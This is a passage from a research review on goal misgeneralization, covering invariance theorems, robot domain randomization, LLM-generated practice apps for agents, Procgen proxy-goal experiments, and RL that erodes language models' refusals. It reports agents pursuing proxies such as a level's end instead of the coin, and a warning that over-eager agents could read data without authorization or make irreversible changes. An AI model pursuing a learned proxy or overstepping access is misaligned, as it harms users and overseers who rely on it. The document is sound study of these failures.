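Dock-seeking is a harder case, because it doesn't rely on decoration. The robot's position and the parcel's position are both ancestors of the reward, since the robot has to be where the parcel is, so a correct representation must keep both. But if every training parcel lies at the dock, the robot's position alone predicts the reward, and nothing in the data shows that the parcel's position matters. Even with a representation that keeps both, the policy could still head for the dock. Putting some parcels on shelf 7 would help, but that changes where things are at the start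 of a level, whereas the theorem's environments differ in how a given state looks.

The experiments used very few environments. In the simplest experiment, the state had three variables, and the third was a noisy copy of the second variable's value one step earlier. With three training environments, the algorithm dropped the copy and had no generalization error when the researchers set the copy to new values. Ordinary least squares kept some weight on the copy, so its error could grow without limit.

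In another experiment, the agent had to swing up a pole on a cart. The researchers added a copy of one true reading, multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test environment. They also added noise to the true reading, which increased the incentive to rely on the copy. Over ten random seeds, their method had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than pooled training or IRM. Pooled training failed even without the noise. Two environments were enough here, but the researchers knew which reading was spurious and made it vary between them.

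More recent work mostly keeps these assumptions or makes their drawbacks clearer. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) uses a version of the block MDP in which the irrelevant part of the world has its own dynamics but must start and evolve independently of the part the agent controls. A light that follows the parcel from level to level violates this assumption. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) applies the idea to the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, and its proof assumes that environments affect the data only through the spurious factors. *VIGOR* (2026) does not need varied training scenes because it artificially alters clean images and requires consistent predictions, but the designer has to choose the alterations.

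Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that invariant features may be impractical to find even with enough variation. In some problems, an exhaustive search can find them from a moderate number of samples, but no fast algorithm can if a certain sparse recovery problem is as hard as they assume. They measure how far apart the environments are with a separation parameter, and for one kind of shift, halving it quadruples the number of samples needed per environment.

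### Average return and its failures

Ordinary agent training uses none of these methods. It pools experience from all levels and maximizes average return, so it is the analogue of ERM, with high reward in place of low loss. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes Zhang and colleagues' method as a rare example of explicitly using extra structure to generalize.

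Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound for ERM in the Gaussian model of the previous section, with their more general covariances. Let *a* be the length of the invariant features' mean vector, and let σ be the smaller of the invariant features' standard deviation and the minimum standard deviation of the spurious features. If a linear classifier has an accuracy of at least Φ(2*a*/σ) in every training environment, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, it will be wrong at least half the time when the spurious means change sign.

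To be that accurate, a classifier with weights of total length 1 needs an average signal of at least 2*a*. The invariant features can supply at most *a*, so the spurious features must supply at least *a*. When the spurious part changes sign, it cancels or outweighs the invariant part. The theorem assumes that there are no more environments than spurious dimensions.

How much this matters depends on how informative the invariant features are. With the earlier shape score (mean 1, variance 1), a classifier that uses only shape is right 84% of the time, and the bound applies only to classifiers that reach 97.7% accuracy, assuming the spurious features are at least as noisy. If the shape score's mean is 0.1, the shape-only classifier is right 54% of the time and the threshold falls to 58%. Chen and colleagues consider the second kind of case realistic because they expect spurious features to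 far outnumber invariant ones. The theorem doesn't prove that ERM reaches the threshold.

The linear guarantees for invariance methods don't cover agents either, because agents use neural networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a non-linear predictor can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still rely on spurious features elsewhere. They construct it by drawing a ball around the spurious mean of each training environment (and around its mirror image for the other label), large enough to contain nearly all the training data. The predictor uses only invariant features inside the balls and behaves like the ERM predictor outside them. Its behavior outside barely affects IRM's penalty, because almost no training data lie there.

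With three training environments and 100 spurious features of variance 1, one choice of the theorem's constants gives a predictor that matches the ideal one on all but about four in a million training inputs. A typical sample lies about 10 units from the mean of its own environment. In a new environment whose spurious mean is at least 34 units from all the training means and their mirror images, the predictor behaves like ERM on about 97% of inputs. If the spurious correlations are also strong enough and reverse, it is wrong more than 94% of the time. The corresponding robot would look for parcels in any warehouse that resembles the training ones and drive to the dock in all others.

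The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the penalized IRM objective would barely penalize it, but not that training would find it. A network might well learn a simpler rule that uses the shape everywhere. Whether it does depends on inductive biases that the theorem doesn't cover.

### When pooling is enough

Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments roughly cover the space of possible ones, generalization is no longer a problem, but ERM could be expected to do as well as an invariance method. Suppose the dock score's mean is 1 in half of the pooled data and −1 in the other half. The score then has the same distribution for spots with and without a parcel, so ERM gives it no weight, even without knowing which half a sample came from. Similarly, if the parcel is equally likely to be in any of 20 places, a robot that always goes to the dock earns a point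 in one level out of 20, while one that finds the parcel earns a point in every level. Maximizing average return therefore already favours the intended goal by a wide margin.

This can fail if something else in the level reveals where the correlation holds. Suppose parcels lie at the dock in warehouses with grey floors and elsewhere in warehouses with red floors. A non-linear policy can learn to go to the dock whenever the floor is grey, because that saves it a search, and it will wrongly go there in a new grey warehouse whose parcels are on the shelves. The developer has to break the link between dock and parcel within each floor colour as well as overall.

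Pooling also needs stronger variation than an invariance method does. In the coloured-digit experiment by Lin and colleagues, the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. That difference is enough to show that the colour is spurious, but in the pooled data the colour still matches the label 85% of the time and predicts it better than the shape does. In the test, where the colour matched the label only 10% of the time, ERM's accuracy was 14.5% and IRM's was 66%.

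## What do developers vary, and what do they leave fixed?

Pooled training removes the agent's reliance on the dock only if the generator often puts parcels elsewhere, so it matters a lot what real generators change from one level to the next. Robotics developers publish a list of the parameters they vary and their ranges. Developers of language-model agents mostly leave these choices to a pipeline in which another language model writes whole practice applications.

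### Randomization in robotics

Robot developers randomize mainly because their simulators are inaccurate. A policy trained with a single mass may crash a real drone that is a few grams heavier. Training on a range of masses should prevent this if the range includes the drone's real mass.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) trained drones in simulation to race several at a time, then flew them against a five-time Swiss champion. It randomized the drone's physical properties and starting state, partly so that the policy would react to what it senses instead of replaying memorized commands. *GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) trained a drone to balance a pole. *GS-Playground* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to find a cube using two cameras and lift it to a target. *Scaffolding Dexterous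 Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (de Bakker, Hejna and colleagues, 2025) trained a four-fingered robot hand to use everyday objects such as hammers and bottles. The table lists the main factors each paper randomized.

| Robot | Physical properties and delays | Starting state | Sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing drone | mass ±5%; thrust, torque, drag and inertia ±10%; delay up to 40 ms | position ±0.5 m horizontally and ±0.3 m vertically; tilt ±20° | measurement noise; other drones sometimes missing from the observations |
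| Pole-balancing drone | mass, inertia and motor lag ×0.9 to 1.1 | | |
| Cube-lifting arm | | cube ±5 cm lengthwise and ±10 cm sideways; target ±10 cm sideways and 3 to 8 cm up | camera position ±2 cm per axis, camera angle up to 5°; brightness, contrast and exposure |
| Four-fingered hand | joint stiffness and damping ×0.3 to 3; noise on actions | object positions | noise on joint readings |

Many of these draws are independent by construction. Haridevan and colleagues scale mass, inertia and motor lag independently, and draw new values every ten episodes. Jia and colleagues perturb each camera independently in every parallel copy of the simulation. De Bakker and colleagues draw stiffness and damping once for each parallel copy, independently of the other copies, and keep them fixed throughout training. This makes each copy unusually close to what the theorems call an environment. It is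 also known which copy each sample came from, but the training algorithm, PPO, doesn't use this information.

Randomization can help. Haridevan and colleagues trained one pole-balancing policy with fixed parameters and another with randomized ones, then tested both on 1,000 episodes with randomized parameters. The policy trained with randomization earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for the other, although it had earned slightly less during training. The test varied the same properties as training, so the improvement was in handling factors the designers had already thought of.

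Some claimed gains are less clear. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot model to imitate simulated demonstrations of laboratory work with randomized layout, clutter, cameras, objects, lighting and positions. Its average success rate fell from 71.1% on familiar scenes to 70.0% on altered ones, and they suggest that the randomization explains why the drop was small. But π0, an existing robot model that had not trained on their data, went from 63.3% to 63.2% in the same comparison, so the altered scenes may not have been much harder.

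### Nuisances and separating factors

None of the physical properties in the table carried information about where a robot's reward was. A heavier drone needs more thrust, but the next gate is in the same place. The drone has to learn to compensate for its weight whatever goal it pursues, so randomizing the mass penalizes clumsy policies without favouring one goal over another. Varying a nuisance factor like this can make an agent more capable, but it doesn't rule out any proxy goal, just as random floor colours did nothing to separate the parcel from the dock.

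Mass, drag and delay also fall outside the block MDP theorem, as heavier parcels would, because they change what the robot's actions do, and the theorem covers only changes in how things look. Of the factors in the table, camera pose and image brightness fit the theorem best. Randomizing them excludes policies that can recognize the cube only at one brightness or from one angle, but a policy that recognizes the cube under any lighting can still have the wrong goal for it.

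Some of the randomization does separate goals, even if the designers had other reasons for it. At its nominal position, the arm's target is directly above the cube, so a policy that grasps the cube and lifts it straight up could succeed every time. Jia and colleagues move both the cube and the target, and success requires bringing the cube within 1 cm of the target. If the two offsets are independent, a straight lift can succeed in fewer than 2% of levels, so "lift the cube" and "bring the cube to the target" earn very different rewards.

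Jia and colleagues also trained a robot dog to find a red traffic cone, randomising the cone's position and the dog's starting pose in each episode. This rules out "go to that corner of the room" as a proxy. But unless the scenes also contain cones of other colours or other red objects, "go to the cone" and "go to the red thing" lead to the same behaviour in training. The maze agent that preferred a yellow gem to a red line was trained with the same kind of ambiguity.

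A factor that isn't on the list stays fixed. De Bakker and colleagues' list doesn't include friction, which has a default coefficient of 1 in their simulation settings, or 2 for the fingers. Nor does Geles and colleagues' list include the positions of the seven gates on their 75-metre track. The drone observes its own position as well as its distance from the gates, so learning to follow one path through the room can earn the same reward as learning to fly through the gates. The difference doesn't matter while the drone races only on that track, but it would if somebody moved a gate.

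Developers also keep some factors tied together on purpose. Ren and colleagues write that "randomization never rewrites the experiment". The heating button stays attached to the heater, and the glass rod stays with its rack. The first tie is sensible because pressing the button turns on the heat. The second is more like the parcel and the dock, because if the rod is always in its rack, demonstrations of a robot fetching the rod also show it going to the rack.

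Even variation that separates two goals helps only if the reward favours the right one. De Bakker and colleagues reward the hand for moving a marked point on an object along a planned path and keeping its fingertips in contact. A vision-language model chooses the point, so its position on the object can vary. When the hand had to put a bottle on a plate and the point was on the bottle's upper half, the policy often laid the bottle on its side, which brought the point closer to the plate. These levels distinguish "stand the bottle on the plate" from "bring the point to the plate", but the reward favours the second, and randomizing joint stiffness doesn't change that.

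### How developers build practice apps

A language-model agent calls tools, such as functions that search for flights or cancel an order. Training it on real services is slow and expensive, and many services have no interface for programs or can't be reset after a mistake. Developers therefore have language models write imitations of these services.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe one such pipeline, Agent World Model, in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They used it to generate 1,000 small apps with GPT-5, for about $57 per hundred. People supplied little beyond the names of 100 popular websites.

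1. The model proposes scenarios, such as an online shop or a travel service. A classifier keeps those that involve creating, changing and deleting records, and a filter removes near-duplicates. Caps on each category stop shops from crowding out everything else.
2. For each scenario, the model writes ten tasks that a user might request. The prompt requires tasks that an agent can complete through tools alone, and tells the model to assume that the user has already logged in.
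3. The model designs a database that can support these tasks and fills it with sample records. An app has about 18 tables and 129 records on average. The records must make every task possible from the start.
4. The model designs the tools and writes the code behind them. An average app has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code. All the apps offer their tools through the same standard interface, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).
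5. For each task, the model writes a checker that compares the database before and after the agent's attempt. GPT-5 then reads the checker's findings and the record of the attempt, and decides on the result. A completed task earns 1 and a partly completed one 0.1.

The pipeline runs the generated database and code, and returns any error message to the model for repair, up to five times. This catches crashes but not subtler faults. Two language models reviewed 100 of the apps. One found bugs in 74% of them and judged that bugs blocked 14% of the tasks, while the other found bugs in 83% and judged that they blocked 11.5%. In training, about 4% of attempts ended with an error in the app itself.

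Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-GENESIS*, built apps that agents operate through the screen, as a person would. The apps imitate mini-apps, small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat. An existing agent first attempts each task in the real mini-app. A code-writing model then uses the screenshots and actions from that attempt to build a web app that supports only that task. Even a failed attempt is useful, because it shows how the app looks and how its pages connect.

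The model also writes a reward function that inspects the app's internal state. For "order a beef burger without onions", the example function gives half the reward if the cart contains a burger and half if it contains no onion, so an empty cart also earns half. The model then reviews its own code and writes a script that tries to complete the task by the ideal route. If this fails, it starts again, up to five times. About 17% of the 1,118 apps failed every time, but Cao and colleagues kept the last version of each so that they could compare the results fairly with training on the real mini-apps.

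Both teams call each app an environment. Under the theorems' definition, each of Cao and colleagues' apps is a single level, while each of Wang and colleagues' apps is a batch of about ten levels.

### Training on more apps

Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on 10, 100 and 526 of their apps, then tested it on three existing benchmarks. Training on 10 apps made the model much worse, which they attribute to overfitting. With 100 apps it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved further.

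After training on all 526 apps, the model scored 64.5 on BFCLv3, which tests whether a model calls functions correctly, up from 54.9 before training. The improvement came from the simpler tests, while the score on multi-turn tests fell slightly, from 39.4 to 38.0. On τ²-bench, where the agent handles customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, the success rate rose from 15.8% to 22.6%. On MCP-Universe, which uses real services, it rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%.

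The comparison doesn't isolate the number of apps, because more apps also meant more tasks. The 526 apps came with 3,315 tasks, while ten apps have at most 100. A full training run used 96 steps with 64 tasks each, so the model trained on each of the 3,315 tasks about twice. If the run on ten apps was equally long, the model trained on each task at least 60 times. It may have overfitted to the tasks rather than to the apps. An experiment that kept the number of tasks fixed and spread them over more or fewer apps could show whether the number of apps matters separately from the number of tasks.

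Cao and colleagues trained a screen-operating agent on 240, 480 and 969 synthetic apps and also found that it improved steadily with more apps. But they measured this improvement on 149 further apps from the same generator, so it only shows generalization to new apps from a familiar source. With all 969 apps, the agent completed 49.0% of these test tasks, compared with 38.9% before training. On the corresponding real mini-apps, its success rate rose from 36.9% to 42.3%, or from 55 tasks to 63. After training on real mini-apps instead, it completed 61. The synthetic apps are evidently about as good as real ones for training, but a difference of two tasks is too small to show that they are better.

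Training on more apps does not guarantee broad improvement. Wang and colleagues also tested a model with 8 billion parameters that another team had trained on 191 synthetic apps from a pipeline called EnvScaler. The training raised the model's success rate on τ²-bench from 26.4% to 39.4% but lowered its BFCLv3 score from 53.8 to 36.8. Wang and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler, which builds its apps from existing task sets, had used tasks that resemble those in τ²-bench. If so, the features the apps shared mattered more than the number of apps.

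All these results measure task success, so they show that skills carry over to new tasks but not which goal the agent learned. Suppose one agent aims to do only what the user is entitled to ask for, and another aims to carry out any request. On a benchmark where every request is legitimate, the two get the same score. To tell them apart, researchers would need to include requests the agent should decline and examine how it responds, rather than only count completed tasks.

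### What the apps have in common

Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions between their apps and almost no overlap in tool names, and the scenarios kept covering new topics as the collection grew. The average distance between apps was about the same whichever of three language models wrote them, so they conclude that the apps' diversity comes from the design of the pipeline.

These measures compare the text and code of the apps. Two apps can have no function in common and still reward the same habits. In all of Wang and colleagues' apps, the user has already logged in, the agent has at most 20 turns, a badly formatted tool call ends the attempt with a penalty, and the same kind of judge decides the reward. In all of Cao and colleagues' apps, the agent sees a phone-sized screen in the style of a WeChat mini-app. The pipelines are also designed to remove every task that can't be completed,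 so apart from tasks that a bug has broken, an agent never meets a request that it can't or shouldn't fulfil.

Some of these constants have visible effects. The apps include no situations in which the agent should refuse, and the format penalty discourages refusals. BFCLv3's hallucination category includes requests that none of the available tools can serve. Training lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on this category from 76.4 to 70.8, though the 4- and 14-billion-parameter models hardly changed. Wang and colleagues think the format penalty is the likely cause of the drop. The rules "call a tool" and "call a tool if it helps" lead to the same behaviour in every app, so no number of further apps of this kind would distinguish them.

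A more dramatic example is the agent's memory, which was limited to the last three turns during training. When the 4-billion-parameter model could see its full history at test time, its success rate on τ²-bench fell from 22.6% to 9.4%. A model trained with its full history performed almost the same when that history was shortened. The drop is a failure of capability, not of goals, but it shows that training on 526 different apps did little to prepare the model for a change in a factor that was the same in all of them.

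Permissions may be the most important feature that developers leave fixed. Every task begins after login, so the user's permission to act has zero variation in the theorems' terms, and the apps don't train the agent to respect limits on access. Wang and colleagues warn that an over-eager agent could in principle view data without authorization or make irreversible changes. They recommend training such agents on access control before anyone uses them in production.

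The number of apps therefore overstates the number of independent environments. Iterative feature matching requires fresh random variation in every round, but new apps from the same pipeline differ only in what the pipeline varies. A thousand more apps would have new shops, databases and tool names, but the user would still be logged in to all of them.

### Proxies that nobody listed

There is still good reason for optimism about wide variation, because designers can break a proxy without knowing about it. Suppose some accidental regularity, such as the correct record being the newest one in the database, holds in each app with a probability of 99%, independently of the other apps. The chance that it holds in every app is 90% with ten apps, 37% with 100, and only 0.5% with 526. Less reliable regularities would break with far fewer apps. A pipeline that writes a new database for every app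 can break thousands of these regularities without anyone listing them. This would explain the poor results with ten apps and the recovery with 100, although those results don't prove it.

The same calculation shows why shared templates matter. If the 526 apps came from 20 templates and the regularity depended only on the template, the chance that it held in every app would be 82%, rising to 100% if the regularity came from the pipeline itself.

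Designers can also break many proxies with one general rule. Cao and colleagues require every app to contain distractors, wrong items placed alongside the right one, so that the agent can't find the right item too easily. If a menu offers only one burger, an agent can succeed by ordering the first burger it sees. With several burgers on the menu, it has to read the request. Designers don't need to predict whether the agent would

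have picked the first burger, the biggest picture or the top of the page, provided that the right item isn't always in the same place.

The racing drones are the best evidence that diversity of this kind can work. Geles and colleagues first trained four drones together, each with its own policy. The drones almost never collided, because they had settled into racing lines that kept them apart. But when each policy raced against copies of itself, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average. Each policy had apparently learned to rely on its partners' habits as a proxy for avoiding other drones, which worked well in training.

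The researchers then trained a policy against a much wider range of opponents. It faced earlier versions of itself three quarters of the time and policies from a pool of 20 others the rest of the time, including some that flew as fast as possible and ignored the other drones. The resulting policy completed about 90% of the race against three copies of itself. In races with up to eight drones, twice as many as in training, its crash rate averaged 23%, compared with 78% for policies trained alone. Training included no human pilots, but in four races between three drones and the human champion, no drone collided with him.

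Geles and colleagues knew that opponents' behaviour mattered and varied it, without needing to describe the habits their first drones had relied on. They left the gates where they were. A pipeline that varies everything its designers think of, and much else by accident, will make many proxies fail in at least one app. It is less certain that one app in 526 is enough to change what the agent learns, since an agent that follows the proxy still earns full reward in the other 525.

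## What does an agent learn when a proxy accompanies the goal in every environment?

Training data contains evidence against a proxy only if the proxy fails somewhere, even if only in one app out of 526. If every warehouse keeps its parcels at the dock, the link between dock and parcels is invariant in the training data, so a method that relies on invariance alone cannot reject the dock as a proxy.

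An invariance method may even favour the dock. It still optimises for predictive accuracy among the features that pass its test, so if the camera picks up the dock more clearly than the parcel, the dock gets more weight. Chance, the agent's inductive biases or something it learned earlier then steers it towards one or the other.

### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl and colleagues call this situation goal-environment ambiguity. Let *U* be the utility function that the developers reward and *V* a rival with the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. *V* "substantially diverges" from *U* if, under some distribution, every policy that maximizes *V* scores very badly on *U*.

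Their lemma that such training may produce goal misgeneralization has a short proof. An agent that follows an optimal policy for *V* under every distribution also acts optimally for *U* under the training distributions, so its training record is perfect. A training strategy that may output any agent with a perfect record may therefore output this one. Under the distribution where the two goals diverge, the agent is as capable as before but performs very badly on *U*.

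Having "the same set of optimal policies" is a strict condition. If the robot earns its point only by picking the parcel up, then parking at the dock satisfies "go to the dock" but earns nothing, so training is not ambiguous between that goal and the intended one. But a slightly more specific proxy, "pick up whatever is at the dock", has the same optimal policies in training as the intended goal. Ruling out one proxy may therefore not rule out a closely related one.

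The first evidence on what agents learn from such training came from video games.

### A fixed location

Langosco and colleagues adapted four games from Procgen, which generates levels automatically so that agents have to learn general skills instead of memorizing moves. Unless they state otherwise, they trained each agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and gave it only the pixels on the screen as input. In each game, they held one relationship fixed during training and changed it for the test.

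| Game | What varied in training | What stayed fixed | What the agent pursued in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | layout and obstacles | coin at the right-hand end | the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | maze layout | cheese in the upper right corner | the upper right corner |
| Maze with line | maze layout, position of the goal | the goal was both yellow and a line | a yellow gem over a red line, 89% of the time |
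| Keys and Chests | maze layout | twice as many chests as keys | all the keys, including useless ones |

In the CoinRun experiment, the agent ran past the coin, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this example to illustrate goal misgeneralization. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else earns any. Langosco and colleagues also calculated a baseline with an invisible coin to find out how often an agent would hit the coin by accident. The trained agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so it didn't ignore the coin entirely.

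They then trained further agents with the coin in a random place in some of the levels. Doing this in 2% of the levels, or 2,000 of the usual 100,000, improved the results greatly, and larger shares helped more. The variety in the layouts alone had not separated the coin from the end of the level.

In the first maze game, a mouse looks for cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Agents did better on fully random mazes as the region grew, but kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

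Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because the corner had become an imperfect guide to the cheese. One possible reason is that a mouse that runs to the corner and then looks around still finds the cheese, only a few steps late. The training discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a ten-step detour reduces the reward by about 1%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a proxy can be almost optimal on average when levels that distinguish it from the goal are rare. A proxy can also be almost optimal when such levels are frequent but following it loses almost no reward in each one.

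Variety in the layouts may even be part of the problem. Langosco and colleagues list two preconditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, and there must be a proxy that matches the goal in training but diverges from it later. An agent trained on a single layout would tend to memorize a sequence of moves and get stuck in a new level, whereas one trained on thousands of layouts can reach the end of almost any level. That skill lets it continue past the coin.

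### Two cues on one object

In the second maze game, the yellow line was at a random position, so no location could serve as a proxy. The 89% preference for the gem comes from 102 test runs, leaving out those in which the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

The goal moved in every level of this game, which is the variation that would have fixed CoinRun. But moving an object never separates its colour from its shape. To separate them, the designer would have to recolour the line or add yellow objects that give no reward.

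This training does not determine whether the right goal is lines or yellow things. Langosco and colleagues count the result as misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines. An agent that went to the red line would have earned the same training reward but disappointed a designer who wanted yellow things.

### A means to the goal

In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In a training level with, say, three keys and six chests, each key lets the agent open another chest. In a test level with six keys and three chests, any key beyond the third is useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which is displayed in a corner of the screen.

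The keys differ from the dock and the corner because they cause the reward. A method that keeps only the causal ancestors of the reward, as in the block MDP theorem, would correctly keep them. The agent's mistake is about when to stop collecting keys. To correct it, a designer has to vary the ratio of keys to chests, because moving or recolouring them will not help.

Friedl and colleagues' lemma doesn't strictly cover this game, because the two goals have different optimal policies. An agent that collected keys and never opened a chest would have earned nothing. According to Langosco and colleagues, the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, which earned a high reward but wasn't exactly optimal. They suggest that it learned to pursue keys partly because keys give more frequent feedback than chests. An agent can therefore learn to pursue a proxy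 even when doing so earns less than the maximum reward.

### Is it really a goal?

An agent that runs to an empty corner might be pursuing the corner or just repeating a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test that compares how well the path is explained by an agent moving towards some goal and by a "device" that reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. If the agent explanation makes the path more probable and the path earns little reward, they count the behaviour as goal misgeneralization.

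The researchers tried the test on a 20 by 20 grid. It assigned a probability above 99.9% of being goal-directed to paths that led straight to the goal's old location, and about 7% to paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. They generated these paths by rule instead of training agents, so the result shows that the definition can separate clear cases. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For the four games, the only evidence that the agents had goals is where they went.

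### What breaks the tie?

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal, either because they use simpler features or because they give more frequent feedback. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests that agents might learn simple goals because these fix fewer of a network's parameters. In a network with three parameters, a goal that fixes one leaves a plane of solutions, while a goal that fixes two leaves only a line, so training is more likely to reach the plane. "Go to the end of the level" is a simple goal in part because it doesn't require the network to recognize a coin. The idea was untested when posted, and one reader replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more.

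Simplicity can't be the only factor, because two parts of the same CoinRun agent learned different proxies. PPO trains an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, while in a typical run the critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall. The actor had learned to keep moving right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall, although both had trained on the same levels with the same reward.

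Brown and Young studied ties between colour and shape by changing the training object. They used mazes of 8 by 8 squares and 12 objects, each red, blue or black and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of every agent on a second object, which gave 96 more. Their analysis of preferences covers these 108 agents. They also trained 190 agents with distractor objects in the maze, bringing the full dataset to 298. They then tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

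An agent trained on a red cross never saw red and crosses apart, so either could become its goal. Shape usually had more influence than colour, but this depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

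Brown and Young then built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. It gives each feature a value and adds up the values of an object's features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a ceiling, and more salient features take a larger share. With their fitted saliences and feature values starting at zero, the cross takes about two thirds of the value of a red cross, while red takes 56% of the value of a red diamond.

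In this model, an early goal can also survive later training. Suppose all features are equally salient and the ceiling is 1. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamonds a value of ½ each. If the developer then switches to a red cross, the cross starts at ½ because it is red, and training adds the missing ½ by giving ¼ to red and ¼ to crosses. The agent ends with ¾ for red, ½ for diamonds and ¼ for crosses, so it values diamonds twice as much as crosses, although it trained on a cross most recently. An agent trained only on the red cross would give crosses ½.

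The real agents showed the same pattern. After an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red was stronger than before, and its preference for crosses was far weaker than that of an agent trained on the red cross alone. Early goals also persisted when the two objects had nothing in common. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a cross of another colour still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, because nothing in the second stage discouraged those preferences.

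Reversing the order of two training objects could change the final preferences if the objects shared a feature. But a version of the model that ignored the order predicted behaviour almost as well as the full version, while a version that ignored the first stage did much worse. So for these agents, which goals they had trained on mattered more than the order. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed. Averages over a hundred agents should be fairly robust to chance, but the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond comes from only two training runs.

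### The same training, different goals

The seed, which determines a network's starting weights and its training levels, can matter a great deal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the yellow-line game with 5-by-5 mazes and pure colours. They trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels.

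Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave agents a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Most went for the gem, and several had no preference. When the red line was replaced with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most remained good at navigating. The agents had behaved much alike in the first test because it didn't distinguish between the rules they had learned. Langosco and colleagues had also found the preference for the gem across several seeds, but they tested it only against a red line.

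Ramanauskas and Şimşek think the cause is how the agent receives colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. Against a black background, a yellow line appears in both the red grid and the green grid, and the agent needs only one of them to find it. Which one it comes to rely on is arbitrary. An agent that relies on the red grid can't see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid sees both objects, which differ there only in shape.

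They tested this with 100 new agents and black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly. Those that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts, but the first preference accounted for only about half of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Another result contradicts the explanation. A red line on black appears in just one grid, so agents trained on it should have had no arbitrary choice. Yet they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't know why.

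Developers can also miss goals that agents rarely learn. Of 512 agents trained on a white line, one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the true rate is one in 512, a developer who trained 20 agents would have about a 4% chance of seeing such a case.

Visibility partly explains why agents followed colour in one maze and shape in another. The original game shrank each image to 64 by 64 pixels before the agent saw it, which left two or three pixels per square in the largest mazes. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the line disappeared in about half of the levels they sampled, and the gem in only about a fifth. Some of the 89% in the original experiment may therefore come from levels where the agent couldn't see the red line. Brown and Young's images had 128 by 128 pixels for a much smaller maze, so their agents could see shapes clearly.

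But shapes were also visible in the rebuilt game, and agents still preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The choice of colours and shapes must matter too, as the red cross and red diamond suggest. These studies differ in several of these ways at once, so we can't tell from them how much each one contributes. They do show that "agents prefer colour" and "agents prefer shape" are both too general to be useful to a developer whose training environments always pair the two.

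### Ties in language-model training

A similar tie arises for a language model when every training task calls for the same kind of response. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems that all had answers. On such problems, the policies "answer every question" and "answer every question that has an answer" earn the same reward. Although every prompt gave the model the option to reply "I don't know", the training could cut the refusal rate on unanswerable questions by more than 80%.

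One model with 7 billion parameters refused only 8% of unanswerable word problems after this training. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, it refused 85%. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although all the unanswerable training problems were mathematical. Its score on ordinary school problems fell from 90% to 85%. The change did not work for the smallest model, which still refused only 4% of the unanswerable word problems.

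The same habit may affect coding agents. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed. The agents made unnecessary changes to the code in 35% to 65% of cases. The researchers suspect the cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly always require a change, though they did not train any models to test this.

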